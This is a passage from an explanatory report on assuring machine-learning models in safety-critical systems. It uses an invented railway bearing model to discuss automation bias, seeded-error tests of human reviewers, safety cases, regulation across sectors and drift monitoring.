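At the invented railway, a mechanic reviews the bearing model's recommendations. The mechanic needs enough time to look at more than the score, and needs information the model didn't use. If the screen shows only the temperature reading the model used, a faulty sensor will distort both the model's score and the mechanic's judgment. A hand-held thermometer or a look at the grease would give the mechanic an independent check. The mechanic also needs skill. Adelard notes that noticing a problem depends greatly on the operator's experience, and that a wrong but highly plausible output is hard to tell from a right one.

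Mechanics must have the authority to refuse a recommendation, and refusing should take no more effort than accepting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A system that lets mechanics accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for every refusal could have the same effect.

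Finally, the alarm load must be low enough for mechanics to examine each alarm properly, which is hard when almost 96% of them are false. Even then, if mechanics review only the alarms, they will miss the six failures a year that the model doesn't flag. Those six are among nearly 119,000 unflagged scores, or about one in 20,000.

### Automation bias

People sometimes accept a machine's advice when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. Researchers call this *automation bias*. It can make people follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

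*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch a model's errors, using 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without a model, three with a model's predictions, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marking what the model had relied on.

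Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model's advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations reduced the biased model's harm to clinicians' accuracy by only 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study neither shows a benefit nor rules one out. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians a clue that the advice was bad, but it didn't restore their accuracy.

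These figures also give a rough idea of how often a model can be biased before it does more harm than good. If a share w of cases come with biased advice and no explanations, the average change in accuracy is

2.9 × (1 − w) − 11.3 × w,

which reaches zero when w is about 20%. The clinicians judged written cases, so the balance could differ with real patients whom they could examine again.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review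 warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers made up the suggestions.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people online for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, which included all four that found no bias. Some of the published effect may therefore come from participants who had little reason to check. That doesn't easily explain Jabbour and colleagues' result, since their clinicians were diagnosing a familiar type of patient. So an operator needs to test its own staff on their own task.

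### Trials outside medicine

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 trained US military operators search for threats in real sonar scans of the sea floor, into which the researchers had inserted artificial targets. In some sessions, software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. When rested, they accepted about 27% of the wrong circles and rejected about 22% of the right ones. They found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it, so the software gave them no measurable help.

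The operators then stayed awake for about 24 hours. They found as many targets as before, but their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. A supervisor who asks tired reviewers how sure they are may therefore learn less than usual. For security reasons, the researchers did not publish the software's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators did better than the software.

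*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments in which students steered simulated ships away from collisions with help from an advice program. In the first experiment, the program recommended the wrong turn in 4 of 32 trials. The students followed 68% of the wrong advice and 72% of the right advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two. In the second experiment, the program recommended eight wrong turns, and a different group of students followed 56.6% of the wrong advice and 75.3% of the right advice. Showing the program's confidence in each recommendation made no significant difference.

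Reviewers can also be too suspicious. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified aircraft, then saw advice and could change their answers. Both members of the public and US Army cadets at West Point rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

People and models can do better together when they make different mistakes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, used 33,819 X-ray images from a security checkpoint. Of the 8,627 images that called for a rejection, inspectors caught 7,787 (90%) and the model caught 8,288 (96%). Each caught items that the other missed, so stopping a bag whenever either one objected would catch more than relying on one alone, but it would also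 stop more harmless bags. The results don't count items that both missed, so they don't show how many would still get through.

Letting a person overrule the model can produce worse results than using the model alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Most participants improved with help from a program that was more than 90% accurate. But on average, participants still did far worse than the program alone, because they missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions.

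### What 50 acceptances out of 58 can show

Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta-area FAA facilities accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations (86%). SMART's suggestions go first to the FAA's command centre, which can forward them to local facilities, so the 58 may not include suggestions that staff there had already turned down.

A high acceptance rate could mean that the advice was good or that nobody checked it carefully. Here are three invented ways to reach 50 out of 58:

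| | Right, accepted | Right, refused | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, careful review | 50 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Perfect advice, overcautious review | 50 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor advice, uncritical review | 25 | 4 | 25 | 4 |

In the last row, reviewers accept right and wrong advice equally often, and half the suggestions they accept are wrong. In general,

acceptance rate = (1 − w) × (1 − r) + w × (1 − c),

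where w is the share of advice that is wrong, r the share of right advice that reviewers refuse and c the share of wrong advice that they catch. One published percentage can't reveal three unknown quantities. The ship experiments show the same problem with real people, since the students followed about three-quarters of the advice in both, but were better at telling right from wrong in the second.

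*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts all four combinations of right or wrong advice, accepted or refused. It treats accepting right advice and refusing wrong advice as appropriate reliance. To count these outcomes for SMART, the FAA would have to judge whether each reroute was right, which means estimating what would have happened on the original route. In a simulator, the tester knows the right answer in advance.

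### Inserting known errors

In a *seeded-error test*, reviewers receive a mix of correct and deliberately wrong recommendations, and the testers count how many of each the reviewers reject. The reviewers also judge similar cases without advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used this design with 35 physicians and other senior clinicians. Each handled 12 simulated medical emergencies: three without support, three with a display of relevant information, and six with both the display and recommendations. The simulated system was 75% accurate. The researchers warned the clinicians that it could make mistakes but didn't say how often.

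Suppose the railway asks 20 mechanics to review 100 cases each in a simulator. It uses old cases for which engineers have stripped the bearings and know their true condition:

| Bearing | Model's advice | Reviews | Times mechanics overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Leave in service (wrong) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Failing | Withdraw (right) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Sound | Withdraw (wrong) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
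| Sound | Leave in service (right) | 1,200 | 36 (3%) |

Overall, the mechanics caught 68% of the wrong recommendations and refused only 4% of the right ones. The first figure combines false alarms with the far more serious misses, which would leave a failing bearing in service. The mechanics failed to catch 40% of these misses.

The mechanics also judged 100 similar failing bearings without advice and caught 75. They caught only 60 of 100 when the model wrongly advised leaving the bearing in service, so the bad advice lowered their detection rate by 15 percentage points. The 95% interval around the 60% is about 50% to 69%, though it may be somewhat wider because each mechanic judged several bearings.

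The seeded errors should resemble the model's real ones. Almost any mechanic would question advice to leave a very hot bearing in service, but the model is more likely to miss a failing bearing that is quiet, which a mechanic may also find hard to spot. The railway should therefore take its seeded errors from failures that the model missed in earlier tests. Mueller and colleagues report a similar overlap in face recognition, where people and programs tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of photographs.

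A short test can also make reviewers look better than they are in daily work, because errors are more common in the test. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was. In the railway's test, 5% of the recommendations were dangerously wrong, compared with about one in 20,000 in service. Spreading the seeded cases over months of ordinary shifts would be more realistic, as long as a supervisor removed each one before it could affect a real train.

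When software ranks several options, a tester can shuffle them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled database search results before showing them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners still spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the software's best match.

### Adding the reviewers to the risk calculation

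If reviewers catch 60% of the model's dangerous errors, 40% still get through. The railway has to include that figure in its risk calculation, together with the right alarms that reviewers refuse:

miss rate after review = m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × r,

where m is the model's own miss rate, c is the share of its misses that reviewers catch and r is the share of right alarms that they refuse. With the test results this gives

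0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 13%.

With human review, the system misses more failures than the model would alone. Each year, the mechanics catch 3.6 of the six failures the model misses, but reject 5.4 of its 54 correct alarms. They would have to reject fewer than 6.7% of correct alarms to improve on the model's 10% miss rate. The model and mechanics together still do better than the mechanics alone, who missed 25% of failures.

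If the trackside detector catches 95% of the failures that the mechanics miss, 60 × 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.39 failures a year will still go undetected, which is more than the tolerable 0.33.

The result depends on what the railway lets mechanics review and overrule:

| Arrangement | Failures missed before the detector, a year | Undetected failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Mechanics review alarms only | 11.4 | 0.57 |
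| Mechanics review everything and can overrule everything | 7.8 | 0.39 |
| Mechanics review everything but can't cancel alarms | 2.4 | 0.12 |

The last arrangement is the safest, and it resembles the rule of stopping a bag if either the inspector or the model flags it. But the workshop can do only 1,500 inspections a year, and the alarms already require about 1,250. Mechanics wrongly withdrew 3% of the sound bearings that the model had cleared, which would add about 3,600 inspections a year.

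As a compromise, mechanics could also review the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases each year, which would add about 150 unnecessary inspections. They could then catch only those missed failures that are in that group. The railway could use the scores of past failures to estimate how many the group would contain.

### Showing advice before or after the person's own judgement

The railway could show the model's advice straight away, or only after the mechanic has recorded an opinion. Recording an opinion first makes the mechanic look at the bearing and leaves a record of what they thought before seeing the advice. But it takes more time and doesn't prevent automation bias.

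In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw AI advice and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. This rate isn't comparable with the 40% of dangerous errors that the railway's mechanics let through, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI's advice was right. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

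Advice had a better overall effect in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 radiography study that also recorded judgements before and after the advice. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. People who commit to an answer first may also stick to it, which could be one reason the aircraft spotters so often rejected right advice. The railway could check whether this is true of its own mechanics by running the seeded test both with and without asking for an initial answer.

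Another option is to help people reach their own judgement instead of giving them an answer. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment with airline pilots deciding whether and where to divert a flight. Continuous hints about relevant information led to less overreliance than a recommendation, and decisions took about as long. Pilots decided faster only when they had both hints and a recommendation. For a mechanic, a hint might be a note that one bearing is vibrating more than its neighbours.

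### Loss of skill over time

A reviewer's catch rate can fall after the test. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that people may begin to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for information themselves. Mechanics who stop examining bearings closely lose practice at the task that lets them catch errors, and new mechanics who have always worked with the model may never learn it. If the catch rate dropped from 60% to 40% and nothing else changed, the miss rate after review would rise from 13% to 15%.

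The railway can check for this by repeating the test every year, including the cases without advice. A fall in the mechanics' catch rate on those cases would be an early warning, especially if the test had too few seeded errors to show a change. Air traffic researchers study a similar problem by having people return to manual control. For example, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* assigned 204 students to two levels of automation in a traffic simulator.

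Mechanics also need regular practice without the model. Switching it off for real bearings would be risky, since mechanics alone miss 25% of failures and the model misses 10%. The railway could instead have them practise on old cases, or record their own opinion on a random tenth of live cases before they see the model's advice.

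## Presenting the evidence to a regulator

The invented railway now has a required miss rate, checked records, test results, figures for each contractor and a measured catch rate for its mechanics. Given only this evidence, a regulator could not tell which result supports which conclusion, or what is missing. Many regulators therefore ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument that ties the evidence together. Paterson and colleagues note that many standards and regulations now require one, including some for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control.

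### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the model misses no more than 10% of failing bearings on this fleet". The evidence might be a record of 29 failures in a row that the model caught. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case by showing that the test was fair, for example that the 29 failures resembled those in service. Without the argument, a regulator can't tell whether the 29 failures came from another railway's trains.

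Safety case authors split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the context in which a claim holds. The whole argument applies only within the stated context. If the railway buys wagons with axle loads above the limit given there, the safety case does not cover them.

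Authors can also reuse the outline of an argument, leaving blanks for the details of each system. This saves work and spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong context can be dangerous.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues developed such outlines at the University of York for a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Developers follow it while they build the model. Each stage produces documents and one part of the argument:

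| Stage | What the developers must produce | For the bearing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the model's role, with the safety requirements that fall to the model | The decision to withdraw a wheelset, the trackside detector, and the limit of six missed failures a year |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and evidence that they capture the stage 1 requirements | A miss rate of at most 10%, across the listed temperatures and loads |
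| 3. Data | Data requirements and the reasons for them, three separate data sets, a log of how people made them, and the results of checks | Traced and relabelled records, with a table of conditions covered |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | The versions tried, and why the engineers chose this one |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and a justification of those data | The 29 failures, plus a set of difficult cases |
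| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the working system, a check of the hardware and software, and integration tests | Tests with the real sensors, including late and missing readings |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a program that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. In stage 1 they require it to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, to report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. In stage 2 they turn these requirements into a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, and must be at least 0.90. A program can score well overall and still fail one of the three requirements, so the developers have to show that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet each of them.

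The score must also hold across different conditions. The example lists six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Stage 3 asks for images of every combination that can occur. The developers in the example have too few images of heavy rain, so they make artificial ones. A regulator should ask about this substitution.

Stage 3 also calls for enough examples of each class, which is difficult for the railway because it has only one failure for every 2,000 scores. Training on equal numbers of failing and sound bearings would help the model learn what failures look like, but it would also make the scores far too high. The engineers would have to recalibrate them before choosing a threshold.

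Stage 5 of AMLAS requires testers to be independent of the developers and to take an adversarial approach. They include more difficult cases than the model will meet in service, so the railway also needs the run of 29 ordinary failures to support its claim about the miss rate.

Developers may have to revisit earlier results in stage 6. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the developers have to repeat the verification on that computer.

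AMLAS mainly covers models trained in advance on labelled data and leaves the safety of the wider system to other methods. Teams have applied it to a wildfire alert, an emergency brake for cars and a system that recommends sepsis treatment. The sepsis team found the first two stages hard because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. These projects show that people can use the method, but Paterson and colleagues are still studying how well it produces a clear safety case. They list how to justify data requirements on safety grounds as one of the open questions.

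### A safety case for the bearing model

The railway's main claim is that, within the model's operating domain, failed bearings will cause no more than one derailment every 30 years. It rests on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more than 10% of failing bearings | 29 failures caught in a row | Did they resemble the failures in service? |
| Review by mechanics adds no misses | A rule that mechanics can't cancel alarms | Will an overloaded workshop keep to it? |
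| The detector catches at least 95% of the failures that the model misses (*weakest link*) | The supplier's tests on failing bearings in general | Do the model and the detector miss the same quiet bearings? |
| At most one undetected failure in ten causes a derailment | Past accidents and near misses | Are there enough of them to tell? |
| Staff inspect bearings outside the operating domain by mileage | Written procedures, and warnings for frost and sensor faults | Would anyone notice a new grease? |

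All five must hold, so good evidence for one can't make up for poor evidence for another. The third is the weakest because the supplier's tests measure something different, and the railway's own trains provide evidence very slowly. Suppose the model misses six failures in the first year and the detector catches them all. By the method used for the run of 29, the railway can conclude only that the detector probably misses no more than 39% of such failures. At that rate, 2.4 failures a year would go undetected, causing a derailment about every four years.

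Waiting for 59 catches in a row would take ten years. The railway could instead run quiet bearings to failure on a test rig, then run those the model misses past the detector. If the model misses 82% of quiet bearings, the railway would need to test about 72 to get 59 cases. Until those tests are complete, the regulator could ask for a second detector of another kind, or openly accept the gap for a limited period.

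The first claim has a less clear-cut weakness, which is that the test failures may not represent those in service. The MLEAP consortium, three organisations that did research for EASA, tested methods for measuring whether data are complete and representative, and identified more than 15 factors that affect these qualities. None of the methods could isolate even some of those factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. A regulator should therefore expect the railway to explain why it believes its data are representative, and should be wary of a single score.

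### European aviation

Regulators ask for such evidence in different ways, and their documents differ in legal force. The National Academies distinguish binding regulations from voluntary standards, which are usually quicker to update. They found that governments had made progress with guidance on machine learning, but that this guidance was not enough on its own for safety-critical systems.

In Europe, binding aviation safety rules already apply to products that contain a model, but the rules written for AI are still in draft. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, setting out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

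EASA is basing these rules on its 2024 concept paper, which is advisory and which EASA describes in the text as not yet definitive or detailed guidance. However, EASA can make parts of the paper requirements for a particular project, and says it already does so through special conditions. The same text may therefore be advice for one company and a condition of approval for another. The June 2026 draft version adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from rules and logic.

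The central idea is *learning assurance*, planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, developers must document every step from raw data to the finished model, test the model on independent data, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new data than in development. This estimate needs care because the MLEAP consortium found that some measures used to calculate it indicate the opposite of what they should.

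Aviation equipment is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first. EASA suggests that software tools organisations use in their work may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies every output. The railway's mechanics would not meet that standard because they catch only 60% of the model's most dangerous errors.

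The aviation industry is also writing a standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Such standards are voluntary until a regulator accepts them as a way to meet its rules, as happened with DO-178C for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), posted that month, still listed the standard as under development. The draft covers only models trained in advance on labelled data, up to level C, and leaves out human factors and information security.

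### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started with individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. When a company proposes something new for an aircraft, the company and the FAA agree on how to show compliance with existing regulations and record this in an *issue paper*. SMART doesn't go through this process because it is a tool for managing traffic on the ground.

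Collins Aerospace used the process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed without much risk. Collins described to the FAA the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only part of a larger program. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, so it is largely the applicant's view. Their paper does not include the test results.

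They report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on how developers build a model. The FAA wants more attention to the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements, and supply evidence, on six characteristics:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error on new cases
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
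- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The difference matters when a supplier is secretive. An outsider with permission to run the model can measure several of these characteristics, but can't reconstruct the development process from the model's outputs. Tests of the finished model also may not reveal that its labels were wrong. For the bearing model, a regulator would need both test results and evidence of how the model was developed.

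### Nuclear power

In Britain, nuclear site licence conditions are binding and require the operator to produce safety cases, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses. Adelard's March 2026 report is advice from a consultant to the ONR, so an operator doesn't have to follow it.

Adelard suggests concentrating on the wider system when that system can tolerate uncertainty about the AI component's reliability. For example, a plant might use a model to plan maintenance if people can verify its output. Adelard also helped with an ONR-supported trial in 2023, writing example safety cases and identifying the parts that were hard to support.

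In September 2024, the ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. It describes what developers should consider, such as human factors, system design and management over the system's life. It does not replace the three countries' own requirements.

Nuclear and aviation bodies agree that a model should stay fixed in service, at least for now, so each safety case describes one version of a model. Adelard thinks it would probably be infeasible to assure a model that keeps learning, because someone would have to show that every possible change was safe. The FAA plans to begin with fixed models, and the draft of ED-324 excludes adaptive ones. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed within a defined operating domain.

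### Medicine

In the United States, a manufacturer must first establish whether its software is legally a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. That condition is hard for an opaque model to meet. If the software is a device, the binding requirements depend on its risk, and most higher-risk devices need the FDA's permission before sale.

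In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on the evidence it would like to see for devices that use AI. It asked manufacturers to describe the model, explain where the training and test data came from and how they kept the two separate, report performance for relevant patient groups, and say how they would monitor the device. Separate final guidance covers planned updates that the FDA can approve in advance. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, only makes recommendations, and a manufacturer may propose another way to satisfy the law.

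Medicine also relies more on the person who receives the advice. The National Academies note that models for reading medical images are now common where a practitioner remains responsible for the patient. In many other safety-critical fields, they note, the developer must demonstrate safety before deployment without counting on a person to step in. A manufacturer that relies on a doctor's review should therefore include the results of a seeded-error test.

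### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act is binding law and has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The amendments of July 2026 postponed those for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic or electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws that the Act lists | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

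For aircraft and rail equipment, the AI Act instead requires lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries. EASA began this work for aviation with NPA 2025-07, so when aircraft manufacturers have to comply depends on when the EU adopts the aviation rules. A supplier of hospital or railway software that says its product "complies with the AI Act" should therefore be able to name the articles it means and when they take effect.

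### When the supplier withholds the model

A supplier may offer anything from a brochure to the complete model. The kind of access determines what a reviewer can conclude:

| What the supplier provides | What a reviewer can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test reports | Whether the reported results would support the claim if they are complete | Whether the supplier left out failed tests, and whether the results hold on this fleet |
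| Scores on live data | The alarm load within weeks, and the miss rate after enough failures | How the model behaves in conditions that haven't yet occurred |
| Unlimited runs of a fixed version on chosen inputs | How scores respond to changes, and whether the model reproduces a past score | Whether it fails on inputs that nobody tried |
| Training data and development records | Wrong labels, leakage, gaps in the data and the number of versions compared | What the model learned from the data |
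| Weights and code | Whether this is the version that passed the tests, and proofs of some simple properties | Whether the training data were sound |

A reviewer who has only test reports has weak evidence, because the supplier can choose what to report. Suppose a supplier's model misses 15% of failures, so it should fail the railway's test. The model has less than a 1% chance of catching 29 failures in a row in a test that the railway sets in advance. But if the supplier searches its records of 300 failures for a run of 29 that the model caught, it has about a one in three chance of finding one, and the report would look the same as if the model had passed the railway's test.

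The railway has most influence over access before it signs the contract. It should ask for:

- the right to run the model on inputs of its choice and share the results with the regulator
- the counts behind every test, including failed ones
- a description of where the training data came from, who labelled them and what the supplier excluded
- notice of every change, and storage of old versions and logs for as long as an investigator might need them
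- direct access for the regulator and accident investigators, under a duty of confidentiality.

The railway could also have an independent firm hold a copy of the model and release it after an accident or if the supplier goes out of business. Giving the regulator confidential access can protect genuine trade secrets, but the railway then has to rely on someone else's judgement. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask early what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

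If the supplier will share only its own reports, the railway can make few claims for the model. It could still use the model to add inspections while continuing to inspect every bearing by mileage. A poor model would then waste workshop time without removing an existing safeguard.

Banks also buy models whose design or training data they can't see, and the Reserve Bank of India issued final guidance on these models on 3 December 2026. In *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, Kumari (2026) reports that banks may validate such a model by comparing its outputs with benchmarks set in advance, testing it on past cases, and checking that its outputs are stable and robust. They remain accountable for the results. Kumari reports that the guidance also requires each bank to have a board-approved model risk policy and a senior committee to oversee the approval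 of high-risk models.

The principle of accountability would suit a railway or hospital, but tests of outputs may work better for banks. A bank with 100,000 loans and a 2% annual default rate has 2,000 defaults a year. If its model misses 10% of them, one year's results put the miss rate between about 9% and 11%. With only the railway's 60 failures, the range would be 5% to 20%. A bank can also survive a few bad loans while it gathers evidence, but the railway can't wait for derailments to show whether its model works.

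### Whether safety cases confirm what their authors believe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had failed to identify the serious fire hazard. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to support that assumption. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified".

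Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to overlook or explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety.

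The criticism applies strongly to opaque models because their developers have many results to choose from. The railway could truthfully report that its model gets 99.0% of predictions right and has an AUROC of 0.945, without mentioning that it misses failures in one contractor's wheelsets ten times as often as in the other's.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument gives other people something to criticise. Effective criticism requires reviewers who don't report to the project's managers, can run their own tests and can delay approval. Calling a reviewer independent is not enough. The Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for failing to challenge the work properly. He recommended that safety cases be shorter, written by people who know the equipment, and renamed "risk cases".

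Another reply is to make authors search for counter-evidence. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed listing the reasons to doubt each part of an argument, which they call *defeaters*, and then trying to eliminate them. A defeater may attack the claim, the evidence or the step between them. For the run of 29 failures, the railway might list:

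- the model missed a failure at another depot during the same months, so the claim may be false
- the workshop may not have recorded every miss, so the evidence may be wrong
- all 29 failures happened in summer, so even accurate evidence may not support a claim about the whole year.

The authors have to answer each doubt they list or show that it is unresolved. This counters the habit of collecting only favorable evidence, but they can list only the doubts they think of, and they may choose easy ones. Reviewers should therefore write their own list before reading the authors' answers.

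Adelard mentions producing safety cases as a possible use of generative AI in the nuclear industry. This could worsen the problem of one-sided safety cases, because a language model asked to defend a claim can write a fluent defence whether or not anyone has looked for contrary evidence. Asking the model for objections would be safer, as long as engineers check them.

The railway can also test its reviewers the way it tests its mechanics. Suppose it plants 20 known flaws in a copy of the safety case, such as a miscopied figure or a test on the wrong fleet, and the reviewers find 12 of them, along with nine real flaws. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewers found about 60% of them too, so there were about 15 and about six remain. The real flaws may well be harder to find, in which case more than six remain.

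## Monitoring the model in service and approving changes

A safety case covers one version of a model in the conditions known when it was written. After the regulator approves it, the model's inputs, or their relation to outcomes, can change over time. Such a change is called *drift* when it makes earlier evidence about the model out of date. The supplier may also update the model. An operator therefore has to notice drift, know how to respond to it, and decide how much to retest after an update.

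### Three changes and the signals they give

If new trackside sensors read five degrees too high, the temperature inputs to the railway's model would jump on the day of installation, and false alarms would probably rise within weeks.

If the fleet aged, the base rate might rise from 60 bearing failures a year to 120, with the same warning signs as before. The model would still miss 10% of failures, and alarms would rise only from about 1,250 to 1,310 a year, which is hard to notice. But the workshop would find that 8.3% of alarms were real, up from 4.3%. The trains would be less safe even though the model was no worse, because it would now miss 12 failures a year. Of these, 0.6 a year would also get past the trackside detector, well above the tolerable 0.33.

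The relation between inputs and outcomes would change if the workshop switched to a grease that kept failing bearings cool. If this doubled the model's miss rate to 20%, the model would raise only six fewer alarms a year, and the readings as a whole would look normal because so few bearings are failing at any time. The missed failures would be the clearest sign of the change.

Engineers usually call these changes data drift, label drift and concept drift, although *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for shifts in the model's predictions. The paper, a review of 136 publications, explains that true outcomes are often unavailable while a model is running, so engineers monitor its inputs and predictions instead. This monitoring would reveal the faulty sensors quickly but probably not the effect of the new grease.

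Monitoring inputs can also produce too many warnings. If temperatures typically vary by about 10 degrees, a statistical test on a month's 10,000 readings can detect an average shift of 0.3 degrees, which would hardly affect any score. The railway should compare each month with the same month in earlier years and react only to shifts large enough to change the alarms.

### How long a decline can stay hidden

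Suppose the miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, and the railway wants an 80% chance of detecting this. It accepts a 5% chance of a false signal if the model is still sound. The number of confirmed failures it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.1 and 0.2 the formula gives 69 failures, which take about 14 months to occur.

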